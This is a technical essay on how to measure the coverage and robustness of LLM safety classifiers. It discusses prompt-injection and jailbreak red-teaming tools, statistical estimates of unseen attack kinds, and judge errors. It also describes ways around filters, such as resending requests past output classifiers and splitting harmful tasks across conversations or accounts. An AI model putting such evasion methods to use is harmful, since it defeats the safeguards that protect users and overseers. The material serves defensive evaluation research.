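| ASPIRE, both | 52.4% of tests | 96 unique vulnerabilities |

A developer who compared AutoPI's strategies by success rate alone would choose the narrow one and get training data for 11 fewer techniques than the broad one would provide. In 99% of its successes, the narrow strategy kept a technique from the original handwritten attack, and it found no new techniques after the hundredth attempt. The broad strategy had found 24 techniques by then and later found seven more.

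The narrow strategy covered fewer techniques than the broad one despite having more successes, so the number of successes doesn't explain the difference. In random samples of 98 successes from each, the broad strategy covered 22.9 techniques on average and the narrow one 14.9.

A developer can find attacks that succeed often and also cover many techniques. ASPIRE did best on both measures when it combined exploration and exploitation. AutoPI's two strategies together succeeded in 70.6% of scenarios and covered 32 techniques, though running both took more resources.

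AutoPI's coverage may still be overstated, because the program writes its attacks from the same list used to measure them. Damianakis and Psounis therefore also compared the attacks' embeddings, which do not depend on the list. The closest rival was PIMiner, an attacker that builds a library of strategies before it begins. In samples of equal size, AutoPI's broad strategy covered 22.9 techniques and PIMiner covered 20.4. AutoPI's attacks were about as varied as PIMiner's according to one embedding model and less varied according to another. In the scenarios where the handwritten attack failed, AutoPI led on variety with both models. Its advantage is probably real, but smaller than the counts of 31 techniques for AutoPI and 22 for PIMiner suggest.

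Damianakis and Psounis's results show which techniques each strategy supplies, but they did not train a defender on AutoPI's attacks. We therefore can't tell from their results whether a model learns more from 31 techniques with fewer successful attacks or from 20 techniques with more successful attacks.

A technique that never succeeds is also hard to interpret, because the defence may resist it or the attacker may have used it badly. Splitting up the text, rewording it and appealing to emotion never succeeded for AutoPI's broad strategy, but each worked for at least one rival attacker against the same model. Against the much more robust Claude Haiku 5.5, the broad strategy succeeded in only six of 97 scenarios and covered nine techniques. Six successes can't cover many techniques, so this result doesn't show that the model resists the other 25.

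### What the denominator does to the result

A coverage figure depends as much on the list as on the attacks. If Damianakis and Psounis added six techniques that AutoPI didn't cover, its coverage would fall from 31 out of 34 (91%) to 31 out of 40 (78%) without any change in the attacks or the model. The 91% is a share of the techniques they had listed by October 2026, not of the vulnerability space. Their list also lags behind attackers, because a new class has to appear in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents, which excludes any class that one attacker keeps secret. Estimating how many classes are missing requires a statistical approach.

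Counting combinations makes the denominator much larger, because the 132 sub-techniques form 8,646 pairs and 374,660 groups of three. Ordinary attacks often combine techniques, and the median attack in the test collections used three. AutoPI tried only one sub-technique at a time, so its coverage is weak evidence about combinations. Tramèr and Boneh's image classifiers resisted two kinds of attack better when each was used separately than when the two were blended.

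Attacks that combine techniques can also inflate the count. If an attack uses five techniques and succeeds, all five count as covered, even if only one mattered. On a second, smaller benchmark, PIMiner's successful attacks used about five techniques each, while AutoPI's used fewer than two. In samples of eight successes, PIMiner covered an average of 16.9 techniques and AutoPI's broad strategy covered 8.8, although no two of AutoPI's attacks had much in common.

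The author of the list also decides how finely to divide it. The same two sets of successful attacks on Qwen3.6-35B, with the narrow strategy's run extended to 601 attempts, give very different percentages at the three levels of PIAtlas:

| Level | Units on the list | Covered by the narrow strategy | Covered by the broad strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 6 | 5 (83%) | 6 (100%) |
| Techniques | 34 | 20 (59%) | 31 (91%) |
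| Sub-techniques | 132 | 35 (27%) | 78 (59%) |

Another author could classify attacks differently. Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 earlier classifications and found that no two divided attack construction in the same way. One has five categories, another 29 and another 40. None of the 1,488 categories in these classifications required a seventh class in PIAtlas, which is some evidence that its six classes are broad enough. However, Damianakis and Psounis were judging their own list, and very broad classes can fit almost anything.

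Measuring coverage this way also assumes that one successful attack represents its whole technique. To test whether attacks built the same way resemble each other, Damianakis and Psounis clustered attacks by their embeddings. Within one test collection, attacks with the same technique label nearly always fell into the same cluster. Across collections, only 0.3% of pairs with the same label did, compared with 15% of random pairs. This may be because the embeddings also reflect each collection's wording. But a classifier may pick up the same wording, so training it on one collection's version of a technique may not protect it against another's.

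Language models usually assign the labels, and their mistakes affect coverage in an unusual way. Because one success is enough, a single wrong label can add a technique to the total. Suppose a labeller mistakenly sees a certain unused technique in one text out of 200 (an invented rate). Over 400 successful attacks, the chance of at least one such mistake is

$$1 - 0.995^{400} \approx 87\%$$

if the mistakes are independent. Damianakis and Psounis reduced this risk by having Claude Opus 5.5 label each text three times and counting a technique only if two of the labels agreed. On average, any two of its lists of techniques for a text overlapped by 90%. But three runs of one model can all make the same mistake. Labels can also go missing: the model's own safety filter stopped 5% of the requests, which removed about a tenth of PIMiner's successes from the count.

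The attacker's description of an attack would be even less reliable. When AutoPI's language model tried to use a particular sub-technique and the attack succeeded, the labellers found that sub-technique in the text only 73% of the time.

Finally, the count gives every technique the same weight. A technique that worked once in several hundred scenarios adds as much as one that worked in most of them. For a safety classifier, a disguise that ruins the model's answer adds as much as one that leaves it intact, although Cunningham and colleagues found that disguises differ greatly in how much they damage the answer. A developer could weight the techniques by importance, but it is unclear what to base the weights on. For example, making text harder to read was common in the email competition but appeared in only one or two of 13 publicly disclosed real attacks that Damianakis and Psounis examined.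 Those 13 cases are too few, and too skewed towards agents with tool access, to settle which techniques matter most.

The unit used to count coverage can change which defence looks best. An ASPIRE vulnerability is a combination of a harmful consequence, an attack method and the place where the attacker plants the text, so the same method counts twice if the text is planted in both an email and a calendar. PI-Guard, a model that detects planted instructions, lowered ASPIRE's success rate on one benchmark from 52.4% to 42.0%, while another defence, MELON, lowered it only to 51.0%. But MELON removed 18.8% of the unique vulnerabilities and PI-Guard 12.5%, according to Damianakis and Psounis. Neither reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

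### Other quantities called coverage

Some researchers use "coverage" for the range of harmful topics on which attacks succeed. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, give an attacking language model 14 safety policies, such as those on violent crime and privacy. They count a policy as covered if more than 10% of the attacks on it succeed, ignoring successful prompts that share too much wording with others:

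$$\text{policy coverage} = \frac{\text{policies with a success rate above 10\%}}{14}$$

One strong technique could bring this to 100% if it worked on every policy. Hu and colleagues recognise this and measure diversity separately, by taking 1,000 successful prompts for each policy and counting the distinct topics among them. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, the two measures often moved in opposite directions:

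| Attacking model | Policies covered | Average number of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64% | 196 |
| Untrained, asked to avoid earlier topics | 57% | 225 |
| Trained on successful attacks | 93% | 182 |
| Trained on a less repetitive selection of them | 86% | 346 |

The two columns measure coverage of policies and topics, not attack techniques. Training on successful attacks raised more policies above the 10% threshold but slightly reduced the number of topics. Choosing less repetitive training examples nearly doubled the number of topics but somewhat reduced policy coverage.

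An even easier standard requires only one failure in each category. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) report full coverage of six threat categories based on 47 vulnerabilities. Six vulnerabilities, one in each category, would have met their definition of full coverage.

### How instructions steer the search

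When people search for attacks, their instructions influence which parts of the vulnerability space they reach. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, and found that the instructions varied along 13 dimensions. Some instructions only asked people to make the model behave badly, while others named a specific risk, defined it and gave examples.

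Feffer and colleagues then tested how much such differences matter. They took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human red teamers and adapted each one to three kinds of harm, named at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. They gave these to a language model instead of people. It wrote 100 attacks for each version and refined them automatically against each of five models, whether the same as itself or different, making 22,500 attacks. Another language model judged the answers, of which 20,812 were usable.

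| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Naming a very specific harm instead of a broad one raised the attack success rate from 20.7% to 22.7% for psychological harm, but lowered it from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. Some models may be especially well protected against attacks involving specific physical dangers. The main patterns also appeared when the researchers used a stronger model as the attacker or the target.

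The results for examples and definitions are less certain than those for level of detail. The researchers varied the level of detail themselves, but whether instructions contained examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals they came from. Other differences between those originals could therefore explain the results.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage depends largely on how an exercise is designed. This is clearly true of topics, since an exercise limited to psychological harm can't show that a model is safe from misuse for physical harm. But they measured how often attacks succeeded rather than how many techniques the attacker used, and people given the same instructions might respond differently.

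Developers can also use instructions to spread human attackers across different kinds of attack. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people attack a chat model in 8,360 conversations. A program filled in up to five parts of each person's instructions: the safety rule to break, how aggressively to attack, the kind of use to imitate, a topic the person chose, and sometimes a demographic group to target. Random combinations were meant to keep people from drifting towards familiar or easy attacks the way Redwood's contractors did.

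This spread the attacks fairly evenly over the categories it controlled, which were race, gender and combinations of the two, except for three groups for which the researchers couldn't recruit enough people. Including combinations was useful because the model's failures for particular combinations of race and gender were not just the sum of its failures for each, which testing race and gender separately would have missed.

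It is less clear that the instructions made the attacks broader overall. Weidinger and colleagues compared about 4,000 STAR conversations with similar numbers from two exercises with more open-ended instructions, one by Anthropic and one at the DEF CON hacking conference. They grouped all the conversations into 20 clusters by meaning. The three largest clusters for STAR held 56% of its conversations, compared with 52% for Anthropic's and 43% for DEF CON's. STAR's largest clusters, which covered gender stereotypes, racism and medical topics, matched its instructions. The instructions therefore appear to have moved the attacks to chosen subjects without spreading them over more subjects. The three exercises used different people and models, so this was not a controlled comparison.

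The researchers also included conversations in which ordinary users reported a problem with a chat model. About 44% of these fell into two clusters, one on advice and recommendations and the other on software and image analysis. Only about 1% of the conversations from each of the three exercises fell into those clusters. Many of the complaints may have had nothing to do with safety, but if some did, neither the open-ended instructions nor the carefully assigned ones led many attackers to those topics.

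## Estimating what the collected attacks have missed

Developers can't tell from a list of known techniques how many are missing, so they have to infer this from other evidence: how often random harmful text gets past the classifier, how many techniques have been seen only once, how the classifier handles newly written attacks, and how long people take to find another failure. Each inference assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test, but attackers have a strong incentive to use attacks that don't.

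### What random sampling can rule out

The simplest check is to draw harmful inputs at random from some source, such as user traffic, and count how many the classifier passes. Suppose it passes none out of $n$. If its true false negative rate is $p$ and the draws are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

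Testing 3,000 harmful inputs without a failure rules out failure rates above about 0.1%, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes three million such inputs.

When a test finds a few failures, the lower end of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which that many or more would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which that many or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Redwood's injury classifiers each missed 2 or 3 of 2,447 random injuries. Two misses give an estimated rate of 0.08%, with an interval from 0.01% to 0.30%, and three give 0.12%, with an interval from 0.03% to 0.36%. The two intervals mostly overlap, and the upper end of each is more than ten times the lower end.

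An 80% chance of telling true rates of 0.08% and 0.12% apart would require a separate random sample for each classifier, with roughly 96,000 snippets with injuries in each. Only 2.4% of Redwood's random snippets contained injuries, so people would have to label about four million snippets per classifier. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling is a very expensive way to measure a highly reliable classifier.

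At such low rates, the labels also have to be nearly perfect. Redwood's labellers disagreed on about 0.39% of ordinary snippets, or around 390 in a test set of 100,033. If they wrongly marked three injurious snippets as harmless and the classifier passed those too, the true number of misses would be five instead of two.

Even an exact false negative rate on ordinary inputs would be a poor guide to attacks. Let $D$ be the distribution of harmful inputs in the test and $A$ the distribution that an attacker uses. Let $r$ be the largest factor by which $A$ favours any input in the vulnerability space compared with $D$. Then

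$$\text{false negative rate under } A \;\le\; r \times \text{false negative rate under } D$$

After a million random harmful inputs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate under $D$ is 0.0003%. If $r$ is 1,000, the attacker's success rate is at most 0.3%. But if $r$ is more than about 330,000, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. If the attacker uses a disguise that never occurs in ordinary text, $r$ is infinite. This is how Redwood's final classifier could miss only about one random injury in 1,200, yet contractors could find an input it missed in an average of 26 minutes.

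### Counting the kinds seen only once

A developer who sorts successful attacks into kinds can use the rare kinds to estimate what is still unseen. Let $n$ be the number of successful attacks and $f_1$ the number of kinds that occur exactly once among them. The unseen mass is the chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind. The Good-Turing estimate of it, which Alan Turing devised while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, is

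$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

To see why this works, remove one attack from the collection and check whether any other attack of its kind remains. If none does, that attack would have been a discovery. This is true of exactly $f_1$ of the $n$ attacks. In terms of probabilities, if an attack is of kind $i$ with probability $p_i$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

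which is the chance that an attack belongs to a kind absent from $n-1$ others.

The unseen mass can be small even when many kinds are missing, because the missing kinds are mostly rare. The Chao1 estimate, which comes from ecology, puts a lower bound on the total number of kinds. With $S$ as the number of kinds seen so far and $f_2$ as the number seen exactly twice, it is

$$\hat S = S + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

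Suppose a developer has 200 successful attacks of 30 kinds, of which 12 occur once and 6 occur twice. The estimated unseen mass is 12/200, so about 6% of further attacks from the same source would be of new kinds. However, Chao1 adds about 12 unseen kinds, for a total of at least 42, so more than a quarter of all the kinds would be missing from the training data.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied both estimates to fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of generated inputs to find errors. Inputs correspond to an ecologist's captured animals, and the paths they take through the code correspond to species. Twelve hours into a test of an image library, the fuzzer had run 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them once and 70 twice. The estimated unseen mass was about 7 in a million, and Chao1 implied that the fuzzer had found 78% of the paths it could reach. No input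 had crashed the program, so any crash had to be on an unseen path. This made the unseen mass an upper bound on the chance that the next input would cause a crash, although the 3/n rule gives a much tighter bound of about 5 in 100 million.

Chao1 overestimated how much was missing. It implied about 1,430 unseen paths, but the fuzzer found only 448 more in the next six and a half days, and by then the estimated total had fallen from about 6,370 to 5,408. In other tests, the estimates were too low. For one program, the average number of paths rose from about 7,600 to 10,800 when Böhme extended the runs to 800 hours. A run on the image library seemed to level off at about 2,000 paths, then suddenly reached 2,500. Overall, the estimates became more accurate as the fuzzer ran more inputs.

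Classifier developers have far less data. A fuzzer can run millions of inputs an hour and detect crashes automatically, but someone has to judge whether an attack is really harmful and which technique it uses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the Good-Turing estimate in explaining why models get arbitrary facts wrong, gives an error bound for independent samples. With 95% confidence, the error is at most

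$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{n}}$$

The bound is 36 percentage points for 200 attacks and 5 points for 10,000, but it is cautious. Böhme cites a result that the mean squared error is below $1/n$, which puts the typical error for 200 attacks below about 7 points. Even this lower limit is larger than the 6% estimate in the example.

### Why attackers break the assumptions

Both estimates assume that the attacks are independent and that the probability of each kind stays the same. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts violates both assumptions. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the resulting error adaptive bias. As a fuzzer learns from feedback, its chance of finding a particular error rises, so an estimate from earlier inputs can be too optimistic. They developed new estimators to address this bias. In the kind of fuzzer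 they tested, the bias also shrinks over time, because the fuzzer changes its approach only when it discovers something, and discoveries become rarer. People attacking a classifier can change their approach at any time, for instance after reading about a new technique.

An attacker in mode collapse can make the estimated unseen mass too low. If 1,000 successful attacks use three techniques hundreds of times each, no technique occurs only once and the estimate is zero. Removing duplicates makes the estimate too high. Rainbow Teaming's grid stores one attack for each combination of topic and style, so every combination occurs once and the estimate is 100%. A developer therefore needs the attacks as they came in, before any selection for variety. They should also all target the same version of the classifier at the same threshold, since retraining or a new threshold changes which attacks succeed.

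The estimates also depend heavily on correct labels for the rarest kinds. If 4 of the 12 kinds seen once in the invented example were labelling mistakes, the estimated unseen mass would fall from 6% to 4% and the estimated number of unseen kinds from 12 to about 5. Attacks that combine several techniques need a different version of the formula, which Böhme also describes. This version divides the number of techniques seen once by the total number of technique labels rather than by the number of attacks.

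Most importantly, the estimates cover only what the sampled attackers could have produced. Böhme compares this to a survey of the world's rainforests that leaves out Madagascar, which has many species that exist nowhere else. Even if contractors writing single messages in English continued until they found nothing new, the estimates would still leave out ciphers and attacks spread over several messages.

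Comparing two sources gives some idea of what a single source misses. Of the 3,903 technique clusters that WildTeaming found in WildChat, about 740 (19%) also appeared in LMSYS-Chat-1M. If the two logs were independent samples of the same techniques, LMSYS-Chat-1M would contain about 19% of them all. Its 2,526 clusters would then imply a total of very roughly 13,300, more than twice the 5,688 found in the two logs combined. Some techniques are popular everywhere, which increases the overlap and makes the total too low, while duplicate clusters for the same technique probably make it too high. The total also leaves out techniques that nobody would try in a public chat log.

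Estimates of this kind are still uncommon in machine learning. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) observes that researchers have seldom connected them to the risks of deploying a system. It extends the Good-Turing estimate from situations with no examples to situations with fewer than a required number. This would suit classifier training, because a classifier may need more than one example to learn a technique. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a related method to estimate how many theorems language models know. Neither paper is about attacks.

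### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A language model's answers are partly random, so a query that fails once may still have a small probability of producing a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this probability for a small set of queries, rather than only recording whether each one succeeded, and uses the results to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

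They convert each probability $p$ into a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$ and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

$$\log\frac{1}{n} \approx a\,\psi_n + b$$

Here $\psi_n$ is the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds. If the line holds, the logarithm of the worst probability shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries. In this invented example, it shrinks by a quarter each time:

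| Number of queries | Probability of a harmful answer to the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time, and across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because this takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether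 the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that attackers do not adapt. The researchers checked them only up to about a thousand times as many queries as the test used. A trend among mediocre attacks can indicate that slightly better ones are likely, but not that the sample is missing a different technique that always works.

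A safety classifier normally gives the same text the same verdict every time, so the method would need some adjustment. A developer could extrapolate from how close the lowest-scoring harmful inputs come to the threshold. Jones and colleagues did not test this, and it would require scores that are spread out, unlike those of the reasoning guard mentioned earlier.

### Testing on newly written attacks

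New attacks can reveal failures that are missing from both the training data and the standard tests. In November 2025, Young compared guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Developers may have trained the models on the public prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that five of the models classified correctly.

| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Change in percentage points |
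|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | −57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | −45.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | −37.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | −9.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | −6.5 |

These figures mix harmful and harmless prompts in different proportions. The public set had 500 harmless prompts, while the new set had 10. Young's other results allow an estimate of accuracy on harmful prompts alone. By that estimate, Qwen3Guard still fell from about 90% to between 29 and 36%. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B stayed at about 50%, so its small loss came largely from the change in the mix.

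That stability is a weak reason to favor the model, because the model was right about only half of the harmful prompts in both sets. Its accuracy may also reflect how Young's program read its answers. The model clearly labeled only 12.5% of harmful prompts as harmless, so many of its other errors were apparently answers that the program could not read as a verdict. Sometimes the model answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

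Sampling error cannot explain Qwen3Guard's drop. The margin of error for 145 prompts is about 8 percentage points, which is larger than Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's drop but far smaller than Qwen3Guard's. The wording of the instructions to the model is also an unlikely cause, since Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy varied by only one point across seven versions of them.

Young suspects contamination, meaning that test prompts leaked into the training data, and this would produce the pattern. Overfitting would also produce it, if the model had learned what published jailbreaks usually look like without having seen these particular ones. Young recognises that the results cannot separate the two explanations. The new prompts may also be harder, since some of the business questions could plausibly come from an honest person. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a classifier that sees only the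 message has little basis for telling that person from an attacker.

A better test of contamination would pair each public prompt with a new one that used the same technique for a similar goal. A large drop on the new versions would suggest memorisation, while a drop only on prompts with new techniques would suggest a gap in coverage. Young's new prompts changed the wording and the technique together, and 145 prompts from one source cannot represent all unfamiliar attacks. The results are good evidence that scores on public prompts can greatly overstate robustness, but the 57-point drop does not measure how much of the vulnerability space Qwen3Guard's developers missed.

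The new prompts were also fixed in advance, and adaptive attackers have often defeated defences that did well against fixed attacks.

### Measuring the effort an attack takes

Developers can also measure how long it takes to find a failure. Ziegler and colleagues divided the total time contractors spent on each classifier by the number of successful attacks on it. They randomly assigned each contractor a classifier every day, so that differences in skill would not favour one classifier.

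The resulting times are useful for comparing classifiers under the same conditions but mean little on their own. For example, the contractors' rewriting tool offset much of the increase from adversarial training. The time also depends on the threshold, the attackers' skill and pay, and what counts as a success.

The 3/n rule has an equivalent for time. If successes occurred at a constant rate, $T$ hours without one would give a 95% upper bound of about $3/T$ successes per hour. Attackers in the bounty programme on Constitutional Classifiers spent about 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, so the bound would be about one per 1,600 hours. But attackers learn, so the rate is unlikely to be constant. In Anthropic's week-long public demonstration, every complete success came in the last two days.

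The number of hours is itself an estimate. Sharma and colleagues divided time into equal intervals and counted a participant as active in any interval with at least one query. They chose the interval length that gave the closest match to the hours participants reported in a survey, and those reported hours may have been too high.

For automated attackers, it is more natural to measure effort in queries or computing costs than in hours, but small numbers of successes cause the same difficulty. Anthropic's exchange classifier, for example, had 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and the system it replaced had 13 in 695,000. If the discoveries were independent, the 95% intervals for the discovery rate would be 0.1 to 3.2 per 100,000 queries for the new system and 1.0 to 3.2 for the old one. The new system may be much more robust, but these counts are also consistent with no improvement.

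### When attack success rates are comparable

A lower attack success rate after retraining may not mean that fewer failures remain. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of attack success rates often lack a sound basis. They say the rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence) and must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity).

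One of their examples fails the first condition. Huang and colleagues had reported success rates of 89% for their attack and 31% for GCG, the program that searches for effective tokens. With their attack, they collected 392 answers to each request and counted a success if the answer that a scoring model ranked highest was harmful. With GCG, they collected one answer per request. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of at least one success, so the difference could come mostly from the number of attempts.

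Repetition alone can make a plain request look like a powerful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, at a high randomness setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier evaluation with the same requests reported success rates below 60% for most of the elaborate jailbreaks it tried on that model. Resending the same text would not get past an input classifier that always gives the same text the same verdict, although rewording it might. An output classifier checks a new answer each time, so repetition can get past it.

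Errors by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, can violate the second condition. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge recognises a share $t$ of real successes and wrongly counts a share $f$ of failures as successes, the expected measured rate is

$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each but makes different kinds of mistakes. On the first system, it counts 90% of successful attacks as successes ($t = 0.9$) and 30% of failed attacks as successes ($f = 0.3$), so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, $t = 0.76$ and $f = 0.16$, so the measured rate is 46%. The systems look different although they are equally safe, so researchers need to check the judge separately for each system and each kind of attack.

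*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an attack's measured success can depend on the judge. The researchers tested eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests each. Translating the requests into languages with little training data had the highest success rate of the eight attacks, 96.0%, according to a judge that only looked for phrases of refusal. It had the lowest, 2.7%, according to a language model that also assessed how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 had simply translated the request back into English.

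The number of attempts also changed which attack looked best. On one model, repeated rewriting beat a fictional framing by 32 percentage points when rewriting could produce up to 25 answers and the framing only one. When Nguyen and colleagues limited each method to five answers and ran one rewriting search instead of five, the framing led by 50 points.

Two safety classifiers are comparable only if they also have similar false positive rates on the same harmless text. Otherwise, a developer could lower the attack success rate just by lowering the threshold for flagging text.

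## Limits that more attack data does not remove

If a safety classifier misses an attack because nothing in its training data resembled it, more examples can in principle fix the problem. Other misses would remain even with unlimited labelled examples of every technique, because the classifier may not receive the information that makes a text harmful, or may have too little computing power to work out what the text means. How much these limits matter depends on whether the developer needs full coverage.

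### When the classifier sees only part of the exchange

Suppose the same answer appears in 100 conversations (the numbers are invented). In 90 of them it means what it seems to mean, and in the other 10 the user and the model are using it as code for something dangerous. A classifier that reads only the answer has to give all 100 the same score, so it either passes the 10 harmful answers or blocks the 90 harmless ones. More generally, let $v$ be the part of an exchange that the classifier sees, and let $\eta(v)$ be the share of exchanges with that visible part that are harmful. The lowest error rate that any classifier can reach is

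$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\eta(v),\; 1-\eta(v)\big)\right]$$

which is 10% in the example. More training data helps the classifier estimate $\eta$, but only a wider view can lower this limit. The crowdworkers who attacked Dinan and colleagues' classifier benefited from the same problem when they wrote replies that were offensive only as answers to an earlier message.

Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier reads the prompt and the answer together. They needed no new kind of training data, because they took the classifier they had trained to judge prompts and had it read the answer as well. Against the old pair of classifiers, attackers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight test questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives, after an average of 27 hours' work. Against the exchange classifier they found one, which took 100 hours. Reading the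 prompt and answer together may not explain the whole improvement, because the old system judged answers with a smaller model.

The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair, so the researchers split the work into two stages. In the first version, a cheap classifier read every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a classifier about three times as expensive. Because the first stage only refers exchanges and doesn't refuse them, it can afford many false alarms. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations. The probe refers about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines their two raw scores:

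$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

| System | Running cost, relative to the old pair | Serious vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

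The 0.05% refusal rate comes from running the final system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without affecting users. This rate includes any correct refusals, so the false positive rate may be lower. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of the first Constitutional Classifiers. But the researchers' rebuilt version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of that drop came before the new design.

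Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. No attack got such answers to all eight. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a result at least this good would occur about 15% of the time even if the final system were exactly as vulnerable per query as the old pair, given the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two systems together. The final system may also have universal jailbreaks that the attackers did not find, as the two-stage system without a probe did. No participant in that system's bounty programme found a jailbreak that answered all the questions in that much detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

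A classifier that can stop an answer partway has another gap in its information, because it hasn't seen the rest of the answer. If half of the answers with a certain harmless opening turn dangerous later, ordinary training pushes the score for that opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving the loss at each token $t$ a weight

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

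Here $\bar z_t$ is the probe's raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and $\tau$ (a training setting, not the blocking threshold) controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Tokens with low scores hardly count, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with little penalty and give a high score only once the dangerous part appears. In a harmless answer, a confident false alarm gets a large weight, so training discourages it. This weighting does not supply the missing information, but training no longer forces the probe to make a prediction without it.

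Even a complete exchange may not show whether a request is legitimate. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, make many of the same requests as criminals. According to Anthropic, the difference lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The text can't reliably establish this, because a criminal can claim to be a tester. Verifying users adds information that no collection of attacks contains. Anthropic therefore expects Fable 5 to block such requests until the company has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. In biology, it also plans to give professional researchers access through separate trusted programmes rather than expect the classifier to identify them.

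### Harmless parts and harmful wholes

A harmful task can also be split across several conversations that are each harmless on their own. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues point out in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that a malicious program may consist of routine functions that honest programmers request every day. A user who knows how the functions fit together can request each one separately and then combine them. A filter that judges one conversation at a time never has the whole program to examine, and training it on the separate requests would only teach it to block ordinary programming.

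This argument holds only if the user knows how to divide the task and recombine the results. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this condition can be hard to meet. In the extreme case, a user could assemble any forbidden text from single letters, but would already have to know the text. The danger is greatest when the parts are hard to produce but easy to combine, or when the model will also explain how to combine them.

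The researchers also describe a worst case in which the system permits only two outputs. Each output can carry one bit of information, so a model that followed the user's instructions perfectly could reveal any text one bit at a time. The argument is sound, but a page of 3,000 characters at eight bits each would take 24,000 requests. The model would have to work out the same hidden page every time, and the input filter would have to let the instructions through. A developer who monitors accounts would have a good chance of noticing.

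Monitoring of this kind is the natural response to attacks spread over several conversations. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with user monitoring and access controls. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 include both. Monitoring covers an account's history instead of a single exchange, but an attacker could still split the work between accounts or between different companies' models.

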